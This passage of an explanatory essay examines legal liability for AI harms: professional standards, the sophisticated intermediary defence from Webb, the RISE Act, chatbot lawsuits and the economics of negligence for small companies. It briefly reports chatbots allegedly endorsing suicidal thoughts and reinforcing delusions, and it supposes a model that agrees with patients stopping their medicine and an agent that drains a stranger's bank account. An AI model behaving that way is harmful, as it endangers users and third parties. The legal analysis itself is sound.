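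The lack of a referral system is harder to remedy. The internist knows how to find a radiologist, and the radiologist's certificate shows that somebody has checked their training. A start-up worried about its chatbot can hire a consultant, but there is no generally recognised certificate to help it identify a competent one. It could also buy access to a model that the developer hosts and monitors instead of running the weights itself, but that transfers only part of the work to the developer.

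### Should AI work be a profession?

Courts have mostly refused to treat computer work as a profession. Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States, depending on the definition. He called computer malpractice "a losing lawsuit" because a malpractice defendant must belong to a profession or claim to belong to one. In *Racine County v. Oracular Milwaukee*, a contract dispute that Hackett describes, a Wisconsin court applied eight criteria for a profession, including long formal training, a licensing body, and a duty to put social responsibility before profit. It ruled that computer consultants were not professionals because they had neither state licensing nor an enforceable code of ethics.

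AI deployers still need skill despite that ruling. Section 299A covers trades as well as professions, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court included lorry drivers. New Mexico's similar rule for contracts, in NMOneSource's *Implied warranty to use reasonable skill* (1991), covers anyone who undertakes work that needs some learning, special training or experience. Being classed as professionals would mainly change who decides what counts as good work.

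Traditionally, doctors met the standard of care by doing what other doctors customarily did. Courts never let other industries set their own standard this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand observed that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. According to Peters, the usual reasons for treating doctors differently are that juries cannot easily evaluate medicine and that courts trusted doctors to put patients before profit. An Arizona court gave the second reason when it explained why car engineers cannot set their own standard.

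The law professor Bryan Choi thinks malpractice law fits conventional software better than AI. In his view, a standard based on professional custom suits essential services where experts disagree about the right methods, because it tolerates a range of practices above a minimum of competence. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he favoured strict liability for AI in the near term, partly because society did not yet depend on it as it did on ordinary software. He thought malpractice rules might become suitable later, for questions on which experts still disagree. His argument about dependence is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI.

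Peters's criticisms of medical custom also apply to a future AI profession. He reports that doctors can take as long as a decade to adopt better practices and that they overuse profitable operations. He therefore welcomes the shift from judging doctors by what they usually do to judging them by what they regard as competent. AI companies have at least as strong a financial motive to cut corners, and their methods become outdated faster. Professional status can also make suits harder to win, since a patient normally has to pay an expert witness to establish the standard.

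Licensing raises different objections. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed this as premature because the field did not know enough about how to make software reliable. The American body that sets engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 after very few people had taken it. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is arguably even less mature. Requiring a licence for everyone who runs a model would also cover students and hobbyists, whom officials would struggle to find.

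A legislature could instead require competence only for particular uses. The European Union's AI Act already does this for the people who oversee high-risk systems. A similar rule for health chatbots could require the start-up, whatever its size, to have a qualified clinician review its tests before launch. This would give patients some protection before anyone was hurt and give courts a definite minimum to apply in any later lawsuit.

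## When may a supplier leave safety to a knowledgeable buyer?

Although the specialist standard can raise an expert's duty to the people it serves, a buyer's expertise can lower its supplier's duty, because a supplier may sometimes trust a knowledgeable customer to handle a product's dangers. Courts have worked out the limits of that trust mainly in cases about missing warnings.

Sellers generally have to warn about product risks that they know of or could learn of from the available science. This duty covers every company in the chain of distribution, even one that supplies only a raw material. A product without an adequate warning is legally defective, just like one that is badly made or unsafely designed. The main source for these rules in California is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a case about asbestos and an unusually expert buyer.

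### Five defences with confusing names

Several defences can excuse a supplier that did not warn the injured person. The California Supreme Court called the terminology for these defences "notoriously confusing", because courts in different states use the same names for different rules.

The sophisticated user defence applies when the injured person is the expert. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician heated pipes that still contained refrigerant, which gave off a harmful gas. The manufacturer did not have to warn him, because he held the highest federal certification for this work and the trade had known of the danger for decades. The defence depended on what trained technicians generally know, so it applied even if he had forgotten the danger.

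The sophisticated intermediary defence applies when the buyer is an expert but someone further down the supply chain gets hurt. In *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), a company knew that its ski bindings might not release properly from certain untreated boots. It told a rental shop how to recognise and treat the boots but did not warn skiers, one of whom fell and was injured. The court found that the company had done enough, because the company had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own duty to protect them.

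A related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, covers drugs and medical devices. The manufacturer warns the doctor, who decides what the patient needs to know. The rule depends on a doctor being involved, so it would fit poorly with a chatbot that answers patients directly.

The component parts doctrine protects the maker of a part from liability for the finished product. The rationale is that a company that makes switches cannot monitor every machine that contains one. The protection does not apply if the part itself was defective, or if the maker helped to build it into the product in a way that made the product defective.

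The bulk supplier doctrine applies the same idea to raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a silicone supplier did not have to warn women who received breast implants made with its silicone, even though the supplier knew how the buyer was using it. The silicone was not inherently dangerous, the supplier sold it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing changed it substantially, and the supplier had little part in making the implants.

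The comparison between an AI model and silicone is weak, even though a start-up's chatbot contains the model as a part. A dangerous answer usually comes from the model itself and reaches the customer unchanged. The developer also designed the model, whereas nobody designs sand or kerosene. A developer would have a better argument for the comparison if the start-up had fine-tuned the model heavily and the fine-tuning caused the danger.

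### Asbestos in a cement pipe

Crocidolite is the most toxic form of asbestos. Expert witnesses in *Webb* gave estimates ranging from five to 500 times more dangerous than chrysotile, the common form. During the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest American maker of asbestos products. Special Electric earned a commission and never handled the material.

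Johns-Manville was about as expert as a buyer can be. It once had 30,000 employees, ran a research department and owned one of the world's largest chrysotile mines. It had known since the 1930s that asbestos could harm health, and it did not look to its suppliers for safety information. The plaintiffs' own expert could not name an American company that knew more about asbestos.

The company's plant in Long Beach made a cement pipe called Transite. The formula did not include crocidolite, but traces ended up in the pipe because the plant recycled scraps from other products. William Webb handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979 as a warehouseman and truck driver for a firm further down the supply chain. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In January 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by breathing in asbestos fibres.

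Webb and his wife sued. The jury found Special Electric liable for negligence and failure to warn, but not for defective design. It assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and 33 per cent to others. The trial judge overrode the jury and ruled for Special Electric. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, and the California Supreme Court upheld the reversal in May 2016.

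### What the supplier has to prove

The court adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine from two of the American Law Institute's Restatements. To use this defence, the supplier must prove two things. First, it gave the buyer adequate warnings, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Second, it reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later come into contact with the product.

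Special Electric argued that selling to an expert was enough. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because an expert buyer protects nobody if it keeps its knowledge to itself. Whether a supplier's reliance was reasonable depends on three factors, which a jury normally weighs:

- **The gravity of the risk.** This includes how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. If a product is extremely dangerous, the supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns its customers.
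- **The likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on.** The buyer's knowledge, reputation for care, and willingness and ability to communicate all matter. So does money, since a warning may make the buyer's product harder to sell. A supplier can usually expect a buyer to obey its own legal duty to warn, but cannot ignore known signs that it won't.
- **The feasibility of warning people directly.** A label on a tank of chemicals will not reach the person who buys a bottle of cleaner made from them. A company that sells packaged goods can print a warning on the box.

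Special Electric's defense was weak on both parts. Johns-Manville required a warning label on its asbestos shipments, but a plant supervisor recalled that the bags of crocidolite had none until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville clearly knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other asbestos. Nothing in the record suggested that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former Johns-Manville employee also testified that the company had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

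Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, agreed that the verdict should stand but thought the majority's test was too lenient. She would not have let a supplier stay silent just because its buyer *should* have known of a danger, since warning a direct buyer is almost no burden. If every seller could assume that the next one knew, warnings might disappear along the whole chain. General expertise can also be misleading. Johns-Manville mined chrysotile, which the body clears fairly quickly, so its mining taught it little about crocidolite.

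### A hospital group that buys access to a model

The AI lawsuits so far mostly concern companies that run their own chatbots, so they give little direct guidance on how these factors apply when one company supplies a model to another. The invented hospital group is a favourable case for the supplier. Suppose that, instead of downloading an open-weight model, it pays a developer for access to a model on the developer's servers and builds a chatbot for its patients. The developer's tests have found that the model tends to agree with people who say they want to stop taking a medicine.

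The developer can satisfy the first part of the defence by telling the hospital about this tendency. If it doesn't, it must prove that the hospital knew or should have known. The hospital's doctors know the danger of someone with epilepsy stopping their drugs, but they may have no idea that the model encourages it. The same gap in knowledge weakened Special Electric's defence, because its buyer knew the dangers of asbestos well but may not have known those of crocidolite. The hospital's AI team might have found the problem by testing, but a developer would be unwise to depend on proving that in court.

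The risk that a patient could die counts against relying on the hospital without checking. The developer should ask the hospital how it will supervise the chatbot and what it will tell patients. A developer that sells online can require answers before giving access.

The developer has strong reason to expect the hospital to warn its patients, because the hospital employs clinicians, has a reputation to protect and owes those patients its own duty of care. This could change if the developer learned that the hospital had removed the warnings from its chatbot to make patients use it more.

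The developer can warn patients directly more easily than an asbestos broker could warn Webb, which weakens the developer's position. Special Electric had no contact with Webb, whereas the developer's servers produce every answer the patient reads. The developer could train the model to tell patients to see a doctor before they stop a medicine, and could require the hospital to display a notice. A court might let the developer leave the exact wording to the hospital but still expect it to take these easy precautions.

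If the developer disclosed the specific problem and had no reason to doubt the hospital, its defence would have a good chance of succeeding. Most of the blame for a patient's injury would then probably fall on the hospital, or on nobody if the hospital had also been careful.

### A start-up that downloads the weights

The two-person health start-up is a harder case because nobody at the low-revenue laboratory that published the model knows the company exists. Suppose the laboratory released the weights with a model card, a document that describes how the developer tested the model and what its limits are.

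A model card could count as an adequate warning if it describes the specific danger clearly and downloaders are likely to see it. If the card doesn't mention the danger, the laboratory can hardly argue that it supplied a buyer it knew to be sophisticated, because it doesn't know who downloaded the model. Product law also may not cover free downloads at all, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the gaps in product law's scope.

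The laboratory must then prove that it actually relied on the start-up to warn customers. The California Supreme Court would let a jury infer reliance from the companies' dealings with each other, but the laboratory and the start-up had none. The laboratory's best evidence might be a licence term requiring anyone who builds a product on the model to warn its users, which is more than Special Electric could offer.

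The risk to each patient is as grave as before, but the laboratory has accepted a wider range of risks by giving the model to everyone. It also has less reason to expect a warning to reach patients. Courts judge a buyer's reliability by what a reasonable supplier would know. A reasonable laboratory would know that some people who download the model have no medical training and don't want to put customers off with warnings. The law requires the start-up to warn its customers anyway, which helps the laboratory a little.

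The laboratory's best argument is that warning the start-up's customers is not feasible, since it cannot contact them. It could train the model to include warnings in its answers, but the start-up could fine-tune them away. Older Californian cases about sulphuric acid that another company put in drain cleaner and a chemical that became lighter fluid excused the suppliers largely because they could not feasibly warn the final users. Since *Webb*, a supplier also needs a good reason to rely on its buyer. A victim's lawyer would add that the laboratory made direct warnings infeasible by publishing the weights, when it could have hosted the model and kept some contact with the companies using it.

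If the same two founders bought access to a hosted model instead, the developer would know who they were and could ask about their plans. It would have little reason to trust them to pass on medical warnings, and it could easily protect patients by including warnings in the model's answers. It would therefore have a weak defence for leaving safety to them.

### As the deployer's expertise falls

A developer's defence is weaker when the deployer is less expert. The developer cannot assume that the deployer knows about a danger, so it has to give a warning. Even a clear warning may not be enough if the deployer does not understand it well enough to explain it to customers. More of the duty to protect those customers therefore stays with the developer.

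This does not reduce what the deployer owes. Under the specialist standard, a start-up that gives health advice cannot use its founders' ignorance as an excuse, so the developer and the start-up may both be liable for the same injury. An expert deployer does not take over the whole duty either. Johns-Manville probably knew as much about asbestos as any company in the country, yet the jury still assigned Special Electric 18 per cent of the fault.

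If the jury blames the start-up for 80 per cent of the harm and the start-up has no money, some states would make the developer cover part or all of the missing share, while others would leave the victim without it. Where developers may have to cover that share, they have more reason to find out who their customers are before selling to them, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot do that.

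### The RISE Act

A June 2025 Senate bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would replace much of the inquiry in *Webb* with a fixed rule for professionals. Developers would be immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a "learned professional" used it to serve a client. A learned professional has specialised training and a licence or certificate, is bound by professional standards, and exercises independent judgment when using the tool. The immunity would override state law.

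The developer would have to meet several conditions:

- It must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and any redactions must protect trade secrets unrelated to safety.
- It must give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.
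- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the model can fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes.
- It must not have acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. Claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation could also go ahead.

According to Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her bill would not give AI blanket immunity, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals would still have to check a model's output and stand behind their advice.

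The RISE Act would be more generous to developers than *Webb* in most ways. A professional licence would be enough, regardless of whether the particular doctor understood the model or was likely to warn patients. The immunity would also cover careless design, unless the developer was reckless. But the bill is stricter about disclosure, because a developer could not justify staying silent about a problem by arguing that the professional should have known about it. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wanted a similar rule for asbestos suppliers.

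The immunity would probably protect a model's developer when a hospital doctor considers the model's suggestions before treating a patient. It probably would not when a hospital chatbot answers patients overnight with no clinician involved, even though the hospital is highly sophisticated. The start-up's founders have no licence, so their use of the model would not protect its developer. If they were doctors who reviewed every answer, their use might protect the developer even if they had little money.

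The RISE Act also defines "developer" broadly enough to include anyone who modifies a model or sells it under their own name. A start-up that rebranded an open-weight model and sold it to doctors could therefore claim immunity, but it would first have to describe the model's training data, which it might know nothing about.

The bill was still with the Senate's commerce committee in June 2026, according to *RISE Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

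Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a student comment in a law journal, proposes protecting end users from negligence claims because AI is too complex and unpredictable for them to understand. They would remain liable for reckless or intentional harm, and companies would have more reason to filter out careless uses. Both proposals assign responsibility to whoever understands the technology, but Pearson's works badly with open weights. If the hobbyist's agent broke into a stranger's bank account, Pearson's rule might protect the hobbyist, and the developer could not have filtered anything on the hobbyist's computer.

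### Harms that a warning cannot prevent

A warning helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored a product's warning label cannot win a claim that the label was inadequate. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* predicts that AI companies will argue that another warning would not have changed what the user did. A warning would not have helped the stranger whose bank account the agent emptied, because the stranger was not a user. It also would not stop a criminal who wanted a model that could break into computers.

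For such harms, courts have to decide whether the developer was careless in designing or releasing the model. *Webb* offers little help, because the jury rejected the design defect claim and the California Supreme Court confined its opinion to warnings. A developer could therefore have a complete sophisticated intermediary defence and still lose because a reasonable company would not have published the weights.

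One federal case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (Middle District of Florida, 2025), has begun to address a supplier's responsibility for an AI product's design. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, so the judge had to assume the mother's factual claims were true.

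She let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas that the chatbots expressed. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, so they owed a duty of care. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

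The mother also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had worked on an earlier language model. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The judge held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But she let the claim continue because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and had supplied the computing it needed. In a related ruling, she noted that Google offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies. Google remained in the case at this stage despite the buyer's sophistication.

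The laboratory's weights are a working part of the start-up's chatbot, so a court could reasonably treat them as a component even though they were free. The ruling on public technology therefore might not help the laboratory, although it publishes its model for everyone and assists nobody in particular.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability partly because it is flexible enough for models with so many uses. Negligence also takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. This matters for open-weight models because a laboratory may earn nothing from one that helps thousands of researchers and small companies. A court could weigh those benefits against the danger when deciding whether publishing the weights was reasonable.

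Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence in two ways. Developers would owe a duty to prevent some purely economic or emotional injuries when the model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer. And if a model did something close to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The second change would help the start-up's customers, who could hardly find out what went wrong during training. It would be harder to apply if someone else had fine-tuned the model, because that person might be at fault.

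### Warning others about a user

Several recent suits claim that an AI company should have protected people from one of its users, or protected a user from himself. This duty differs from the duty to warn about a product, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI is the usual defendant, and because it runs ChatGPT itself, it has no expert buyer to rely on.

Twelve California suits are proceeding together as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).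 Neither court has decided what OpenAI owed the people who died. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in a single day, and private plaintiffs filed five more that week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

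Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that AI companies should have a duty to protect or warn. The title refers to a 1976 California case in which the court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior's example is OpenAI's disclosure that it had suspended a British Columbia user's account in June 2025 after noticing concerning behaviour.

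A company can notice such behaviour only if it can see how people use its model. The laboratory that published its model's weights cannot see the start-up's or the hobbyist's conversations, so in practice a duty to warn others about dangerous users would fall on companies that host their models.

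## What happens to safety when small actors owe less?

A lighter duty saves a small company money, but its effect on safety depends on what the company would have done under the heavier one. A company that would have complied with the heavier duty may now take fewer precautions, while one that would have ignored it may take more if the lighter duty is cheap enough to be worth obeying. Economists have worked out when each happens, starting from the negligence formula in United States v. Carroll Towing.

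### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 six barges broke loose from a pier in New York. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge of it had gone ashore the evening before.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) considered whether the owner of a sunken barge was partly to blame for the loss. He reasoned that an owner is careless to leave out a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the resulting loss. He held that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

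To apply the formula to AI, suppose a small company runs a capable open-weight model as an agent with access to its customers' accounts, and an accident would cause $10 million of harm.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Light (password, short list of permitted tasks) | $8,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $58,000 |
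| Full (outside testing and daily log checks as well) | $20,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Light care costs $8,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is careless. Full care costs another $12,000 and prevents another $30,000, so the company should take that too. Courts almost never have figures this exact, and Hand put no numbers on his three variables.

The Hand formula does not include the company's wealth, so a start-up and a bank running the same agent with the same risks and costs owe the same care.

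### When the company cannot pay

A company's wealth affects how it responds to liability. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause treat a liability larger than their assets as if it were equal to their assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one.

Suppose the company in the example has $1 million, and the law requires full care. With no precautions, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything it owns, an expected liability of $10,000. Light care would cost $8,000 but fall short of the legal standard, leaving an expected liability of $5,000 and a total cost of $13,000. Full care would remove the liability but cost $20,000. The company's cheapest choice is therefore to take no care, even though that has the highest total cost to society.

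Under negligence, this problem disappears well before a company can pay for the whole harm. In the example, full care becomes the cheapest option once the company has $2.4 million, less than a quarter of the possible loss. Under strict liability, the company would need $4 million for full care to be cheapest, because a careful company still pays for the accidents that happen anyway. Shavell proved the general version of this result.

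These figures assume that the company knows the odds, cares only about its average costs and loses nothing except its assets. Many founders also value their customers and their reputation, so they would be more careful than the example predicts. The example also assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only half did, the company would need $4.8 million in assets before it took full care. Shavell treats precautions as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how the comparison between negligence and strict liability changes when precautions cost money. Money spent on safety leaves less for a victim to collect, though $20,000 out of $1 million makes little difference.

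Limited assets can also encourage people to start activities that do more harm than good. If the agent earned $30,000 a year, the company would run it carelessly and expect to keep $20,000. Even with full care, the agent would cost society $40,000 a year, more than it earns, so it would be better not to run it.

### A lower standard that draws more care

Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, found that courts can get more care out of a poor company by requiring less. For example, if the law requires only light care, a company that can spend $8,000 on it and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to lose $10,000, will take light care. The total expected cost falls from $100,000 with no care to $58,000, which is still higher than it would be with full care.

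The lower standard works because a company that meets it escapes all liability. Any standard that costs this company less than $10,000 to meet would work, and the strictest of these is best. *Realistic Standards* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2008), a revised version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

A court that knew each company's assets could set the standard to match them, but a statute or regulation usually has to set one standard for many companies. The table shows what companies of different wealth would do under each standard in the example.

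| Company's assets | If the law requires full care | If the law requires light care |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.8 million | No care | No care |
| $0.8 million to $1.6 million | No care | Light care |
| $1.6 million to $2.4 million | Light care, and liable for falling short | Light care, and not liable |
| Above $2.4 million | Full care | Light care |

Only companies in the second row become safer under the light standard, and the richest ones become less safe. Suppose some companies have $1 million and the rest have $5 million. The light standard gives a lower total cost if more than 30 per cent of the companies have $1 million. Otherwise the full standard is better. Ganuza and Gomez show that the best standard can even be lower in a richer population, if most of its members have middling wealth and none of those would comply with a strict standard.

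A lower standard may also stop helping when courts consider causation. A careless defendant normally pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. Light care prevents half of the accidents in the example, so a company that ignored a light standard would owe compensation only for that half. Its expected liability would be $5,000, less than the $8,000 cost of light care, so it would go back to taking no care.

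Dari-Mattiacci (2004), in *Soft Negligence and Cause In Fact*, concluded that the lower standard fails in this way when care makes accidents less likely, but still works when care makes them less harmful. Suppose light care left the chance of an accident at 1 per cent but cut the harm from $10 million to $5 million. A careless company would be liable for the extra $5 million, which is still far more than it has, so it would still expect to lose $10,000 and would choose light care. A cap on how much money an agent can move makes accidents less harmful, whereas a password mostly makes them less likely.

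A legislature could avoid the problem by leaving the court's standard unchanged and having a regulator enforce light care in advance. The company with $1 million would then have to take light care, and could still be sued for not taking full care. Richer companies would still have reason to take full care. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (DeGeest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2005) studies this combination and observes that judges already tend to demand more than regulators do. Enforcing light care in advance requires inspectors who can find the company, whereas a negligence suit requires only that a victim can find it.

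### Making small companies insure

Compulsory insurance keeps the high standard and makes the company pay for the risk through its premium. Suppose the company with $1 million must buy cover for the whole $10 million, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. With no care, the premium is $100,000. With light care, the premium is $50,000 and the precautions cost $8,000, for a total of $58,000. If full care meets the legal standard, the insurer expects to pay nothing, so the company spends only the $20,000 that full care costs. Under strict liability, the company would also pay a premium with full care, but the total of $40,000 would still be the cheapest option.

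The company would not buy this cover voluntarily because going uninsured costs it only $10,000. Shavell notes that if a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on others.

The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it cannot, the premium is the same however the company behaves, and full cover removes even the fear of losing $1 million. Shavell proved that the company would then take no care. Insurance would still help, because an insurer expecting no care would charge $100,000, and a company whose agent earned less than that would stop using the agent.

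American studies have linked changes in insurance to both less harm and more. Owners of underground fuel tanks, many of them small petrol stations, must show that they can pay for leaks. Michigan covered them through a state fund, then closed it and left them to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that wider car insurance had increased road deaths. The results may differ because an insurer can inspect a tank much more easily than it can watch a driver.

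An insurer can check an AI agent's permissions and whether it needs a password, but the owner can change these settings a minute later. Continuous monitoring might work, as it does for drivers who let insurers install recording devices in their cars. Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover, but in January 2026 the insurance-data firm Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

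Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance requirements can also exclude people with few assets from activities they ought to be able to pursue. Requiring a company to own a large sum is even cruder. Shavell (1986) imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected harm.

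### Skill and riskiness

So far we have assumed that every company faces the same costs and risks. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, propose that courts set a standard for each defendant individually, using whatever reliable information they can get. They distinguish skill, which is how cheaply someone can take a precaution, from riskiness, which is how much danger remains when that person takes the same precaution as everyone else.

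In their example, the possible harm is $100. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22 per cent chance of harm, medium care costs $16 and leaves 10 per cent, and high care costs $26 and leaves 2 per cent. Each level of care costs a skilled person half as much and an unskilled person 50 per cent more. At every level, the chance of harm is half the average for a safe person and 50 per cent above average for a risky person. The table shows the cost of care plus the expected harm.

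| Person | Low care | Medium care | High care | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $28 | $26 | $28 | Medium |
| Skilled | $25 | $18 | $15 | High |
| Unskilled | $31 | $34 | $41 | Low |
| Safe | $17 | $21 | $27 | Low |
| Risky | $39 | $31 | $29 | High |

An unskilled person should therefore do less than average and a risky person more. Inexperienced people are often both, so the two rules seem to conflict. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that a person should do less of whatever they are bad at and more of something else. The hobbyist with the exposed agent, for instance, cannot reasonably test a model for dangerous behaviour, so requiring formal tests from him would achieve little. But the lack of testing makes his agent more dangerous than an expert's, so he should be stricter about the precautions he can take, such as blocking strangers' access and not connecting the agent to his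 email.

Their case for lowering standards is weaker than their case for raising them. An unskilled person held to the medium standard can still choose low care for $9 and pay victims an expected $12 for the extra accidents. That total of $21 is less than the $24 medium care would cost. Lowering the standard wouldn't change how careful this person is, but victims would no longer receive the $12. It would also make the activity cheaper, so more unskilled people would take it up. This argument assumes they can pay the damages, which the companies in the earlier example often can't.

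Raising the standard makes skilled and risky people take more care, because they would stop at medium care if the law allowed it. An insurer has no reason to demand more care than the law does, so it won't make up for a lower standard. Ben-Shahar and Porat find that the case for raising the standard is strongest for risky people.

They are also sceptical about adjusting the standard to wealth, because they think taxes redistribute money better than negligence law does. They accept that a small rural hospital may need less equipment than a city hospital, but only because it treats fewer patients, so each machine prevents less harm.

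### Fairness to the company and to the victim

People commonly think that nobody should have a duty to do what they cannot do. A uniform standard also burdens some of those who can meet it more than others. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, medium care costs a skilled person $8 and an unskilled person $24. Under individual standards, the skilled person spends $13 and the unskilled person $9, which is closer to equal. They add that skilled people have often had better opportunities. But some skilled people worked hard for their skill, and it seems odd to reward others for not bothering to learn.

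However, a patient who has a seizure after bad advice is hurt just as badly whether the advice came from a two-person start-up or a hospital. Some legal philosophers think a person's duty to avoid injuring others should not depend on how expensive safety is for them, because otherwise the injurer would decide how much protection the victim deserves. Ben-Shahar and Porat disagree, arguing that if a precaution became ten times cheaper, victims would surely be entitled to expect injurers to use more of it.

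*Negligence and Accommodation* (2017) describes how courts already favour victims on this point. They generally hold defendants to a fixed standard of care but judge a victim's own carelessness by that person's abilities, so defendants must allow for victims' limitations. A court may excuse a confused customer for trusting the chatbot, but the start-up's founders cannot use their inexperience as a defence.

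The argument that small actors should owe less because they cannot do more is weaker when the activity is optional, since a startup's founders could offer a narrower service instead. A lower standard is easier to defend when only informed customers bear the extra risk, perhaps in return for a lower price. That defense does not apply when a hobbyist's AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, because the stranger never agreed to the risk.

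Ben-Shahar and Porat mention a compromise that would leave victims better off overall. Courts could raise the standard for skilled and risky people and keep the ordinary standard for everyone else.

### Fixed costs and where the risky work goes

Some duties cost nearly the same whatever the size of the company. An outside audit that costs $200,000 takes 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $1 million, but 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one earning $1 billion. High fixed costs can drive small companies out of business or lead them to sell to larger ones.

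Small firms' compliance costs may be a reason for lighter duties, but the benefits of compliance matter too. *Should Size Matter When Regulating Firms?* (2012) considers the reporting duties that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put on American listed companies, and argues that looking only at small firms' costs "misses the point". If small firms break the rules more often, making them report also does more good.

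A precaution may prevent more harm when a service has more users. If the $200,000 audit prevented $2 of expected harm per user each year, it would be worthwhile for a service with more than 100,000 users and wasteful for one with 5,000. That reasoning suits the health chatbot, which can only harm its users or people near them. It suits an agent less well, because an agent that can break into computers may do enormous damage even with no users.

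A more concentrated market can be safer. Suppose three companies with $1 million each, each running an agent without precautions, merge into one with $3 million. The merged company has enough to lose that full care becomes the cheapest choice for each agent. But the public would face higher prices and less choice, and one mistake by a dominant supplier would affect more people.

Lighter duties for small companies also give large ones a reason to hand them the dangerous work. *Procurement and Accidents* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2014) studies bidding for a risky project when the winner cannot be made to pay more than it has. In the worked example, a rich contractor would add $20,000 to its bid for full care. A contractor with $1 million would add only $10,000 for the liability it expects, so it could win by bidding $10,000 less. The customer would save $10,000, but the total expected cost of the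 agent would rise by $60,000.

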